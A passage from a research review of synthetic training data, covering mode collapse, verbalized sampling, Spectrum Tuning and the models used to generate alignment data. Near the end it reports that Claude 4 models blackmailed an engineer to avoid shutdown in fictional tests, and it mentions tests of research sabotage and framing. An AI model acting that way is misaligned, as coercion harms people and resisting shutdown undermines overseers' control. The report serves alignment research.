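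A developer who looked only at win rates would have missed this. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's summaries to the human ones more than 96% of the time, so a student's surest way to win was to imitate the teacher. Some of the narrowing is harmless in this task, because the teacher was instructed to write comprehensive summaries, and two comprehensive summaries of the same article have to overlap. The same narrowing would matter far more in answers to a moral question.

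GRPO kept most of the gain in quality, with more than three times the variety of the other two methods. With GRPO, the student trains on its own responses, and the tuned model's data affects it at that stage only through a reward model's scores. This suggests that a student inherits less of a generator's style from its judgments than from its text, though the evidence is only one experiment with one student model.

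Useful traits also pass to later models. Students trained on the original dataset's responses gave safe answers to about 40% of requests about violence. For the Llama student, nearly every method that used the tuned model's careful refusals raised this rate above 95%. Those methods also raised its rate of safe answers to over 99% on requests about cybercrime, which the new training data didn't cover. For refusals, a developer may well want the student to copy one consistent teacher.

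### The text-davinci-002 episode

An early public argument about inheritance concerned text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's first tuned models. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that the model kept returning to a few answers and attributed this to RLHF. When asked for a random number up to 100, the model strongly favoured 97. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later reported that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that human labellers had given the top rating. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models.

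Commentators inferred that text-davinci-002 might have learned its narrowness from those earlier models, if some of them had gone through RLHF. But Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained them, and nobody outside the company could inspect the samples.

Conjecture's later post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argued against this explanation. It tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and didn't find the same collapse on the number prompts. The post concluded that samples from RLHF models are generally not collapsed, so something else in text-davinci-002's training was probably responsible. But this is weak evidence about the samples text-davinci-002 was trained on, because other models wrote them before text-davinci-003 came out. Commenters also objected that the post measured only how uncertain the model was about the next token. A model can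 be uncertain about each word and still write much the same poem every time, and one commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than its predecessor's. The episode is consistent with narrowness passing through data, but the controlled experiments above are much better evidence for it.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a trait passes through text that has nothing to do with it. For example, a developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats and has it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. If this happened reliably, no content filter could stop it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in the open models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and was strongest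 when that set was medium-sized. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one run, Qwen2.5 7B named wolves 50% of the time with the prompt from its training and 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI's models also showed the effect in the original 2025 study, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody can check whether the same explanation applies. For most alignment data, visible style and confidence are probably the larger concern.

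### Many generations

If each model writes the training data for the next, small losses can accumulate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original text. They lost rare content first, which the researchers call early model collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded much less.

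Part of the cause is chance. If a phrase appears in one of every 10,000 documents and a developer samples 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of not containing it. A student model trained only on that sample can't learn the phrase, and neither can a model trained only on the student's output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this experiment threw away the old data each time, which real developers don't do. When they added each generation's output to the existing data instead, the collapse didn't occur. Their theory for linear models shows why. If every generation replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is n times the first. If the data accumulates, new errors form a smaller and smaller part of it, and the total is at most

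$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first.

Later work supports this with some qualifications. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) confirmed that accumulated data keeps models stable. With the size of each training set also fixed, so that the original data made up a shrinking share of it, performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is more pessimistic, proving for a regression problem that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving the model.

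Much of this theory concerns random error, which partly averages out. Tuning adds a bias in the same direction each time, because it makes common answers more common. Suppose that 20% of human responses have a certain style, and that tuning raises the odds of that style to the power 1.5 in every generation. The odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and fall to 0.25^1.5 = 0.125 after one generation, which is a share of 11%. The table shows the style's share of the training data for each generation under three policies.

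| Generation | Only the last model's output | Half original data, half the last model's output | Original data plus all earlier models' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 13% | 10% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 13% | 6% |

If half of each training set is original data, the style's share of the training data settles near 13%. Its share of the tuned models' output settles at about 5%, because each model sharpens what it learned. Keeping all the data from earlier generations slows the decline but doesn't stop it, since the original data shrinks to a tenth of the total by the tenth generation. So if the bias is consistent, developers need to retain the human text and also keep its share of the training data from shrinking.

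The example is deliberately harsh, since it assumes that every generation sharpens by the same amount and that nobody corrects for it. Real tuning data also changes between generations, as developers write new prompts and choose new generators. A style that labellers happened to reward could grow instead.

### Tuned output inside base models

A base model has already learned from other models, including tuned ones, before this process starts. People have published a great deal of chatbot text on the web since ChatGPT's release, and developers train new base models on web text. Some developers also add such text on purpose, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training. A base model can also learn directly from another model's probabilities, and Busbridge and colleagues name the Gemma, Minitron and Apple AFM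 families as examples. The teacher needn't be a tuned model, but the student still learns the teacher's predictions about the text along with the text itself.

The effect depends on how much of the pretraining corpus came from tuned models, which developers rarely publish. If a tenth of each corpus came from the previous tuned model and the rest was human text, the style in the example above would settle at 19%, just below the original 20%. But tuned text could have a larger effect than its share suggests if it comes late in base training and closely resembles the prompts that a developer uses to generate data. A prompt laid out as a question to an assistant is likely to bring out the assistant style.

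The comparisons between base and tuned models suggest that the contamination is still limited. Olmo 3's tuned versions kept only a little over a third of the base model's variety, so the base model still had plenty of variety to lose, despite the instruction data in its training. But the comparisons don't measure how much variety the base model had lost before tuning. If a developer publishes a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added, it would be a cleaner generator, though probably a weaker one. An older base model would be cleaner still.

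### How large is the risk?

Lambert thinks that well-run projects face little risk. On this view, the failures come mostly from models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output, and human data, varied teachers, strict filters and deduplication largely prevent them. A slide in Lambert's course goes further and calls model collapse "an outdated worry". The best argument for this is that the leading models depend heavily on synthetic data and have kept improving.

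That is a convincing answer to the prediction that models will break down, but it is less convincing about coverage. The summarising students improved by the usual measure while losing most of their variety, so rising benchmark scores don't show that a model has kept its variety.

Filters work well for traits that a developer can score. When Shimabucoro and colleagues took one answer from each of five models and trained Llama 2 7B on the least toxic, its toxicity score fell from 71.7 to 42.7, compared with 70.5 when they chose answers at random. But a general quality filter may favour typical text, as preference labels and reward models tend to do. If a filter kept an unusual style only half as often as the usual one, the odds of the unusual style would halve with each round, and a 20% share would drop to 11% and then 6% even without any sharpening by the generator.

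Varied teachers help only where their habits differ, and tuned models from different companies often give similar answers. Removing duplicates reduces the most common phrasings, but it can't restore an answer that none of the generators gave. Human text is therefore the most dependable of Lambert's safeguards, both as training data and as a standard of comparison. A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one may accept a series of small losses, whereas comparing each model with a fixed set of human responses would show the total loss.

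## Can a tuned generator recover the variety it lost?

A tuned generator can recover much of the variety it lost, but prompting alone usually leaves it less varied than the base model. Further training can make it as varied as the base model or slightly more so, but it loses some general ability. Researchers have also trained student models on the output of only one of these remedies, a prompting method called verbalized sampling, and they used maths problems.

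### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. It still leaves some openings too rare, and it adds mistakes because it flattens the probabilities for every word, including words where only one choice is right. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 99.9% and a wrong word the other 0.1%. A temperature of 2 lowers the right word's probability to 96.9%. In a text with 100 such words, the chance of getting them all right falls from 90% to 4%.

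Experiments show the same tradeoff. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) sampled stories from small SFT models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Higher temperatures lowered the stories' judged quality, and past a certain point they added no more variety. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 on prompts with many valid answers. Even at its best temperature, an ordinary tuned model gave fewer distinct valid answers than a model the team had trained for variety.

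### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who described typicality bias, instead propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. They argue that this changes the output because the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set, whereas a request for one joke has a single most typical answer.

In the paper's example, a tuned model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. When the prompt asks for five jokes with probabilities, the model returns five different ones, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to only 0.47, presumably because many other jokes are possible. To draw one joke, a program can divide each probability by 0.47, which gives the first joke a 32% chance and the last one 13%. Using a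 program for the draw makes sense because tuned models are poor at random choices. A developer who cares more about variety than about matching these probabilities can keep all five jokes.

The prompt can also ask for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10. Lower thresholds gave more varied output.

For the story-writing test, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 stories per prompt, five per request, and kept them all. The table shows embedding distance and judged quality, both out of 100. "Several turns" means the model gave its candidates over a conversation.

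| Model | One story per request | Plain list of five | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 / 59.7 | 27.8 / 54.9 | 29.2 / 54.5 | 30.8 / 58.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 / 62.2 | 26.4 / 59.8 | 32.4 / 58.9 | 32.8 / 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 / 63.0 | 41.8 / 59.0 | 49.0 / 58.2 | 48.4 / 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 / 43.8 | 28.6 / 38.2 | 34.8 / 37.8 | 37.2 / 41.1 |

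For these four models, the standard version lowered quality by 3 to 6 points. Spreading the request over several turns lowered it by less than 3 points and gave about as much variety or more. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more, but their story scores don't support this. The standard version raised variety by 10.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 10.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

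Much of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list, whether or not the model also gives probabilities. A plain list accounts for about a third of the improvement for Claude and nearly nine-tenths for GPT-4.1. On jokes, GPT-4.1's diversity score rose from 27.0 to 58.0 with a plain list and to 60.2 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a single request for as many valid answers as possible gave the most varied sets. Verbalized sampling did about as well as that simpler request, or worse.

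Liu and colleagues also tried using a different model for each prompt. They collected 50 answers per prompt and scored the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the best possible total. On real users' requests, the best of 18 models scored 23.8%. Picking the best model for each prompt in hindsight would have scored 33.0%, and a classifier trained to predict that model scored 26.3%. A pool of tuned models therefore has more variety than any one of them, but it is hard to predict the best model for each prompt well enough to get most of the potential gain.

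### Students trained on the output

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions with each prompting method. Qwen3 32B wrote all the solutions, so only the questions differed. They fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before training and 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time. It was 34.3% with plain lists, 36.1% with standard verbalized sampling and 37.5% with its multi-turn version.

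This is good evidence that more varied prompts can help a student, at least in maths. The test didn't include a base model as a generator, so it doesn't show whether verbalized sampling makes one unnecessary.

Verbalized sampling may also help generate the rejected responses in preference pairs. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for plausible but wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems, only 34% of its solutions were wrong. With a version of verbalized sampling in which the model reasons first, 89% were wrong. Adding 1,000 of these wrong solutions to 1,000 correct ones raised a student model's accuracy from 34.1% to 36.8%, compared with 34.4% when the wrong solutions came from direct prompting.

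Verbalized sampling improved simulated users, but not as much as training on human text did. Zhang and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate to a charity, and compared the amounts with real donations. Verbalized sampling reduced the average gap between the two distributions from 0.39 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8B Llama model fine-tuned on real conversations had a gap of 0.12.

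### Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

The stated probabilities can serve as rough sampling weights, but not as measures of truth. Zhang and colleagues checked them by asking for the name of a US state and comparing the probabilities with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages, a stand-in for the models' training text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.13 with verbalized sampling and 0.44 with a plain list, which gives Wyoming the same weight as California.

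Zhang and colleagues call this a proof of concept on a simple task. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) points out that the test measures how often an answer occurs, not how likely an event is. A claim can be common on the web but false. Jhang also cites mixed results on calibration. Asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities lowered its calibration error on two sets of questions but raised it on a third. Other researchers found that the confidences for several candidates often add up to more than 1.

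In Jhang's experiments, models judged how likely a statement was, either with one number or with five weighted estimates. In all 15 setups, the five-estimate version gave fewer answers at the ends of the scale. But the dataset doesn't include correct probabilities, so the less extreme answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

The evidence is somewhat better for descriptions of human opinion and behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared asking a model for the whole distribution of people's responses with asking it repeatedly to answer as individuals. For most general-purpose models, the stated distribution was closer to the human one. A developer could use it to decide how many examples of each position to generate, preferably after checking it against survey data. The developer would need a separate calibration test to use the same numbers as preference labels or as confidence in a fact.

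### The apparent conflict over prompting

These gains seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot undo the loss of variety. Both teams used embedding distance, and the main difference is in what they asked the models to do. Karouzos and colleagues requested one answer at a time, at a temperature of 0.6, and the only change they tested was switching off written reasoning. Their conclusion is broader than their experiment, which didn't test asking for several answers at once.

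Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse when they requested one answer at a time. For poems from the 70B Tülu 3 models, embedding distance was 45.4% for the base model and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the tuned model's distance to about 30%, closing over half of the gap. A different request can therefore bring out answers that the model would otherwise almost never produce. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, likewise found that common prompting conventions may suppress variety.

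Karouzos and colleagues are still partly right, because prompting doesn't restore all the lost variety. Springer and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and they measured how widely the labels varied. They tried direct requests, brainstorming ideas first, and asking for several different stories at once. Asking for several stories helped most, but the tuned models remained clearly less varied than the base models. The gap grew with model size, because larger base models were more varied than small ones, while larger tuned models were mostly less varied.

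### Keeping variety through training

Springer and colleagues propose annotation-anchored training, which separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, each response also has tags, but the loss ignores them, so the model learns how to write a response for given tags and not which tags to choose. At generation, it first samples tags and then writes a response to fit them. With x for the prompt, z for the tags and y for the response, the target is

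$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z),$$

where R comes from pretraining and Q from SFT. Suppose that a third of the stories in the pretraining data take place in cities, but only 3% of those in the SFT data do. Ordinary SFT pulls the model towards 3%, while this method tries to keep the third and change only the writing.

At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56 for story variety, ordinary SFT 6.88 and the new method 8.30, so the new method closed about 85% of the gap. It closed 73% and 56% of the gap for the two smaller models. Its accuracy on general benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT, and its stories were much more varied at a given level of judged quality.

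However, developers can't add this to an existing model, because without the tags in pretraining, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. The experiments also ended with SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning, which causes much of the loss in some model families.

### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning works on existing models. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks in which many outputs are acceptable, including survey answers, poems and draws from numerical distributions. Each training text describes a task and then lists outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can adjust to the examples it has seen. Training lasts one pass because more could make the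 model overconfident.

The researchers sampled 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks with checkable answers and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows averages over Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning from base | Spectrum Tuning from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
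| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 | 45.2 |

Starting from a tuned model worked nearly as well as starting from a base model, so tuning had not permanently destroyed the variety. The largest advantage over the base model came when the prompt contained only a description. When the prompt also included three examples, the base model was only five outputs behind.

Spectrum Tuning also brought the proportions of the models' answers closer to their targets. Sorensen and colleagues measured the divergence between the models' probabilities and target distributions, mostly of human responses, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average divergence was 0.228 for tuned models, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. The method is therefore promising for contested questions, but the test used short, fixed answers, and matching the split of opinion in a survey is easier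 than arguing each position well.

The retrained models generally do worse than ordinary tuned models on standard ability tests, scoring about the same as their base versions. When people judged responses to open-ended chat requests, the retrained Gemma model gave a greater number of distinct valid responses than the base or tuned version on one set of prompts. On another set it only matched the base model, partly because it often ignored instructions such as a five-word limit.

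### Rewarding unusual answers

Preference tuning can also aim for variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how a developer picks the preference pairs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The preferred response is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected response is the most typical of the poor ones. If five good stories are about lighthouse keepers and one is about a bus driver, the developer picks the bus driver's story as the preferred response even if it scores slightly lower.

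The method, tested on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, works with either a fixed set of pairs or new pairs sampled during training. In ordinary preference tuning, sampling new pairs is more prone to collapse, because a model that has become less varied also produces less varied training data. A low quality threshold would reward responses that are unusual because they are wrong.

Other proposals change the penalty for moving away from the old model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that the usual KL penalty generally gives the best alignment but reduces variety, and that other measures of distance trade one for the other. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal to split the penalty into two parts, one of which is the entropy, or spread, of the new model's output. If the entropy has its own weight η, the optimum becomes

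$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\eta}\, e^{r(y)/\eta}.$$

This is the usual solution when η equals β. In the earlier example of typicality bias, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.1, training raised the old distribution to the power 2.5. Setting η to 0.25 would bring the power back to 1, but it would also weaken the effect of real quality differences, because the reward would be divided by 0.25 instead of 0.1.

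More recent methods train a model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) adds "mode tokens", each of which calls for a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of contested questions with the same name, gives developers similar control over sampling. It reports that reinforcement learning on maths and code preserves more variety after this method than after standard SFT.

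### Can a repaired model replace a base model?

A model retrained with Spectrum Tuning can probably replace a base model as a source of varied drafts for short texts. It produces at least as many distinct valid outputs as a base model and needs only a description rather than examples. Its weaker general ability matters less if a stronger tuned model revises the drafts. There is little evidence on whether it can replace a base model for long documents.

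A developer who can reach a model only through a company's interface has to rely on prompting, which recovers some of the lost variety but doesn't reliably recover all of it. In the BARE tests, persona prompts mostly changed only the story around each maths problem. Prompting may be enough for maths questions, where verbalized sampling has already helped student models. But with moral dilemmas or simulated users, the missing answers may be the ones that matter most, so it would be worth comparing a sample with human text before generating the full dataset.

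The most useful experiment would compare drafts from a base model, a Spectrum-tuned model and a tuned model with verbalized sampling. One tuned model would revise all three sets of drafts, and a separate copy of the same student would train on each revised set. Nobody seems to have done this yet for maths or alignment data.

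## Which generators are used for each kind of alignment data?

In recent work that names its generators, tuned models write almost all of the alignment data, including the documents, where a base model's variety should help most. The main exception is a set of stories about well-behaved AI that Anthropic generated with a base model. None of these developers directly compared tuned and base models as generators, so their results show that their choices worked but not that they were the best available. They learned more about how to use a generator, which in some cases had very large effects.

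*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried to fix this with generated documents, prompts and responses. They mainly measured the misalignment rate, which is how often a model takes the harmful option in tests that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

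### Documents: Anthropic's stories

Coverage matters most for documents, because they shape the student model's predictions about the world, including how AI systems behave. Correctness matters too, because the student may learn invented facts as real ones. Calibration matters mostly because it affects how confidently the documents are worded.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. To change this fallback, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They then gave it ordinary chat training. Its misalignment rate was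 significantly lower than that of a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations tested.

The main text attributes the stories to "a pre-trained model", which could mean almost any language model. The appendix calls it a base model, and the prompt printed there fits this, because it reads as an unfinished document. It begins with the constitution, followed by a statement that Anthropic asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI and an introduction to one that Claude has written. It ends after the story's title, where its text would begin.

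This prompt gets a base model to follow a long specification without examples, but it may reduce the variety of the stories. The base model was predicting what Claude would write, so its stories may reflect what it had learned of Claude's style rather than the full range of human fiction. Kutasov and colleagues don't explain why they chose a base model, and they don't compare its stories with Claude's.

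Claude generated a much larger corpus about the constitution. It listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes (such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress), and drafted documents for each subtype. A fresh instance of Claude then rewrote every draft to fit the constitution better, and a final filtering step removed those that scored poorly.

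The researchers' instructions show where they expected Claude to repeat itself. They asked for critical and neutral documents as well as positive ones, and banned seven common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. Favourite plots and attitudes are harder to spot and ban than favourite names. They also told Claude not to invent facts about the world, a rule that a tuned model can probably follow better than a base model.

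Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens.

Documents also seem to teach some things better than chat data does. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers, students remembered less of the constitution. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents and instruction data that promoted concern for animals. On a test with new scenarios, the student trained on documents scored 47.9% and the one trained on instruction data scored 41.7%. However, the documents were much longer, so the first student learned from more text.

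### Documents from six tuned models

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used only tuned models to generate its data. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text. In some runs, about 1% of the text consisted of generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the base model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with them. The rate also fell sharply on questions from a textbook that the researchers had excluded when generating the documents.

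An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to generate about 559,000 documents. For the later version, Tice and colleagues list those two and four open models, two of them from the Olmo 3 family, which together wrote 14.9 million documents. All six are tuned. The researchers didn't test a base model as a generator or compare the six with each other.

In the draft, documents from two generators reduced the misalignment rate to 4% when the researchers also removed most other text about AI. In the closest matching run of the later version, the rate was 2%. More generators may have helped slightly, but the rate without any documents also differed between the versions (41% and 45%), so other things had changed too.

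The documents look repetitive in places. Tice and colleagues print several samples, and three of them (a news article, a lecture transcript and a textbook chapter) contain a bulleted list of the AI's motives that begins with its "safety-first" orientation or preference. Real news articles rarely include such a list. The repetition is partly due to the prompt, which required every generator to discuss the AI's preferences and why it rejected the alternative. Still, asking for a different format evidently didn't change the text much.

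OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests how well these documents work elsewhere. OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of them and a copy on documents about misbehaving AI, then put both through reasoning training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the first model behaved better than the second, but the gap was smaller than in the original study. On more realistic chat and agent tests, neither was consistently better. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better.

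Narrow coverage is one possible reason. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 test questions, so the documents were close to the test and all had the same structure. Anthropic's documents were more varied and helped in situations they didn't describe. But Anthropic's student models also learned about their own intended character and went through some safety training, which OpenAI left out on purpose, so the generator is only one of many differences.

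Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, but it worked much less well than their scenario documents. This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it seems to, because the stories came from a different source, the AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was plot and scenery. A small model may also have had trouble applying a story's lesson to a question about, say, shutting down a data centre.

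### How other developers plan for variety

Several other teams in 2026 named the models that wrote their documents. Most were teaching a model invented facts to study its behaviour, not to prepare it for release, but the generator's job is the same.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) divided the work among three Claude models. Opus 4.6 helped describe a fictional world, Sonnet 4.6 proposed document types, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest, wrote the text. BARE, in which a tuned model revises a base model's drafts, instead used its strongest model for the last step. *Propensities Please* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used GPT-4.1.

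| Documents | Generator | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, first stories | Unnamed model | Base | 14 million tokens |
| Kutasov and colleagues, constitution | Claude | Tuned | Over 300 million tokens |
| Tice and colleagues | Six models | Tuned | About 11 billion tokens |
| *Shallow Beliefs*, larger corpus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tuned | About 200 million tokens |
| *Propensities Please* | GPT-5.6 Luna | Tuned | 2 million tokens |
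| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | GPT-4.1 | Tuned | 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact |

These teams get variety from a plan rather than random sampling. For each fact, the GPT-4.1 team generated 75 types of document, 40 ideas for each type, and between one and ten documents for each idea. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a grid that pairs every AI behaviour on one list with every format on another. With 300 behaviours and 100 formats, the grid contains 30,000 different assignments for the generator.

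A grid guarantees coverage of everything the developer listed, but it doesn't change the generator's habits within each assignment. If a tuned model ends 40% of its stories with a grateful user regardless of format and behaviour, 40% of the corpus will end that way. The grid also makes every combination equally common, which doesn't match how often such texts occur in the world, though a developer may want this for rare but important cases.

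### Should the author be varied or well behaved?

A good argument for having base models write these documents is that they can write as a huge range of people and characters. In a tuned model's stories, the people, their problems and the AI characters may all resemble one another, and a student trained on them may learn a stock character that offers little guidance in an unusual situation. The losses of variety in the Olmo 3 stories make this plausible, but nobody has tested it.

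The opposing argument is that the generator should be the best-aligned model available, ideally working from scenarios that people have thought about carefully. A story about a good AI contains many small judgments that no specification settles, such as whose interests the AI notices and when it backs down, and the generator makes them according to its own values. A base model would draw on science fiction for some of them, whose influence the documents are meant to counteract.

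The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of variety. A developer wants stories with many kinds of people, cultures and dilemmas, but not the full range of AI behaviour. A tuned model's narrowness is therefore much less of a problem in the AI character's values than in the rest of the story. Anthropic put the constitution first in its story prompt to try to get varied stories and a narrower range of AI behaviour from a base model. It is hard to judge whether this worked without a measure of the stories' variety.

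A more capable model can be less well aligned. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 to generate data in which Claude advises users on ethical problems, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. This seems a sensible precaution, but they didn't measure whether data from Opus 4 would have made the student model worse.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post, speculates that a very capable model might recognise generated documents as fabrications, conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it, and come to mistrust them. One reply in the comments was that developers can tell the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. Another was that a model is unlikely to understand its situation well enough during pretraining for this to matter, and that by the time it does, the documents will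 already have had their intended effect.

This concern doesn't clearly favour either kind of generator. A base model's text is closer to human writing, so it is probably harder to recognise as fabricated, but that doesn't make it more honest. Labelling the documents openly would address the problem for both kinds.

### Prompts

Coverage matters most when generating prompts, because the generator doesn't have to know the answers. Calibration matters only for getting the proportions of different kinds of prompts right. For example, if every prompt contains an ethical trap, the student model may learn to treat ordinary requests as suspicious.

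Constitutional AI took most of its prompts from a base model, but Kutasov and colleagues used Claude. Starting from the constitution, Claude listed relevant principles, then kinds of prompt for each principle, then scenarios. Finally, it wrote a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a user's message. The researchers kept finding the same faults, which they listed in their notes to Claude. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and some claimed abilities that the model could tell it lacked. Users introduced themselves by name, gave too much background and organised it too neatly. This fits the evidence that tuned models imitate users poorly unless they are trained on human messages.

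Fixing these faults had little effect on the misalignment rate, which was 2% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the prompts and about 1% with the full process. The difference was within the margin of error. However, the test scenarios were also artificial, so a student model that handled real users' messages badly might still have scored well on them.

The choice of situation mattered much more. The first prompts resembled the tests, giving an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it. It took about 85 million tokens of this data to bring the misalignment rate down to about 1%. The researchers then switched to prompts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Just 3 million tokens of this data had the same effect, and the student also did better on a broader test of alignment. People decided to make that switch, and a more varied generator following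 the original plan might never have produced the advice prompts.

Human text can also make a tuned model's prompts more varied. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write their test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. They found that this widened the range of scenarios, although a few questions had little to do with the source text.

### Responses

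Correctness matters most for responses, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that correctness covers the reasons for an action as well as the action.

They began with about 10,000 transcripts of situations similar to the tests, and used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. Every remaining example showed the right behaviour, but training on them reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. They then sampled responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. These responses included the ethical reasons for refusing. With the best version of the instruction, misalignment fell to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

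For the advice data, the process had six steps:

1. Split the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Have Claude answer it, with an instruction that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer.

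Without the final rewrite, the student's misalignment rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. Training on first drafts therefore barely improved its test results, even though Claude had written the drafts with the constitution's values in mind.

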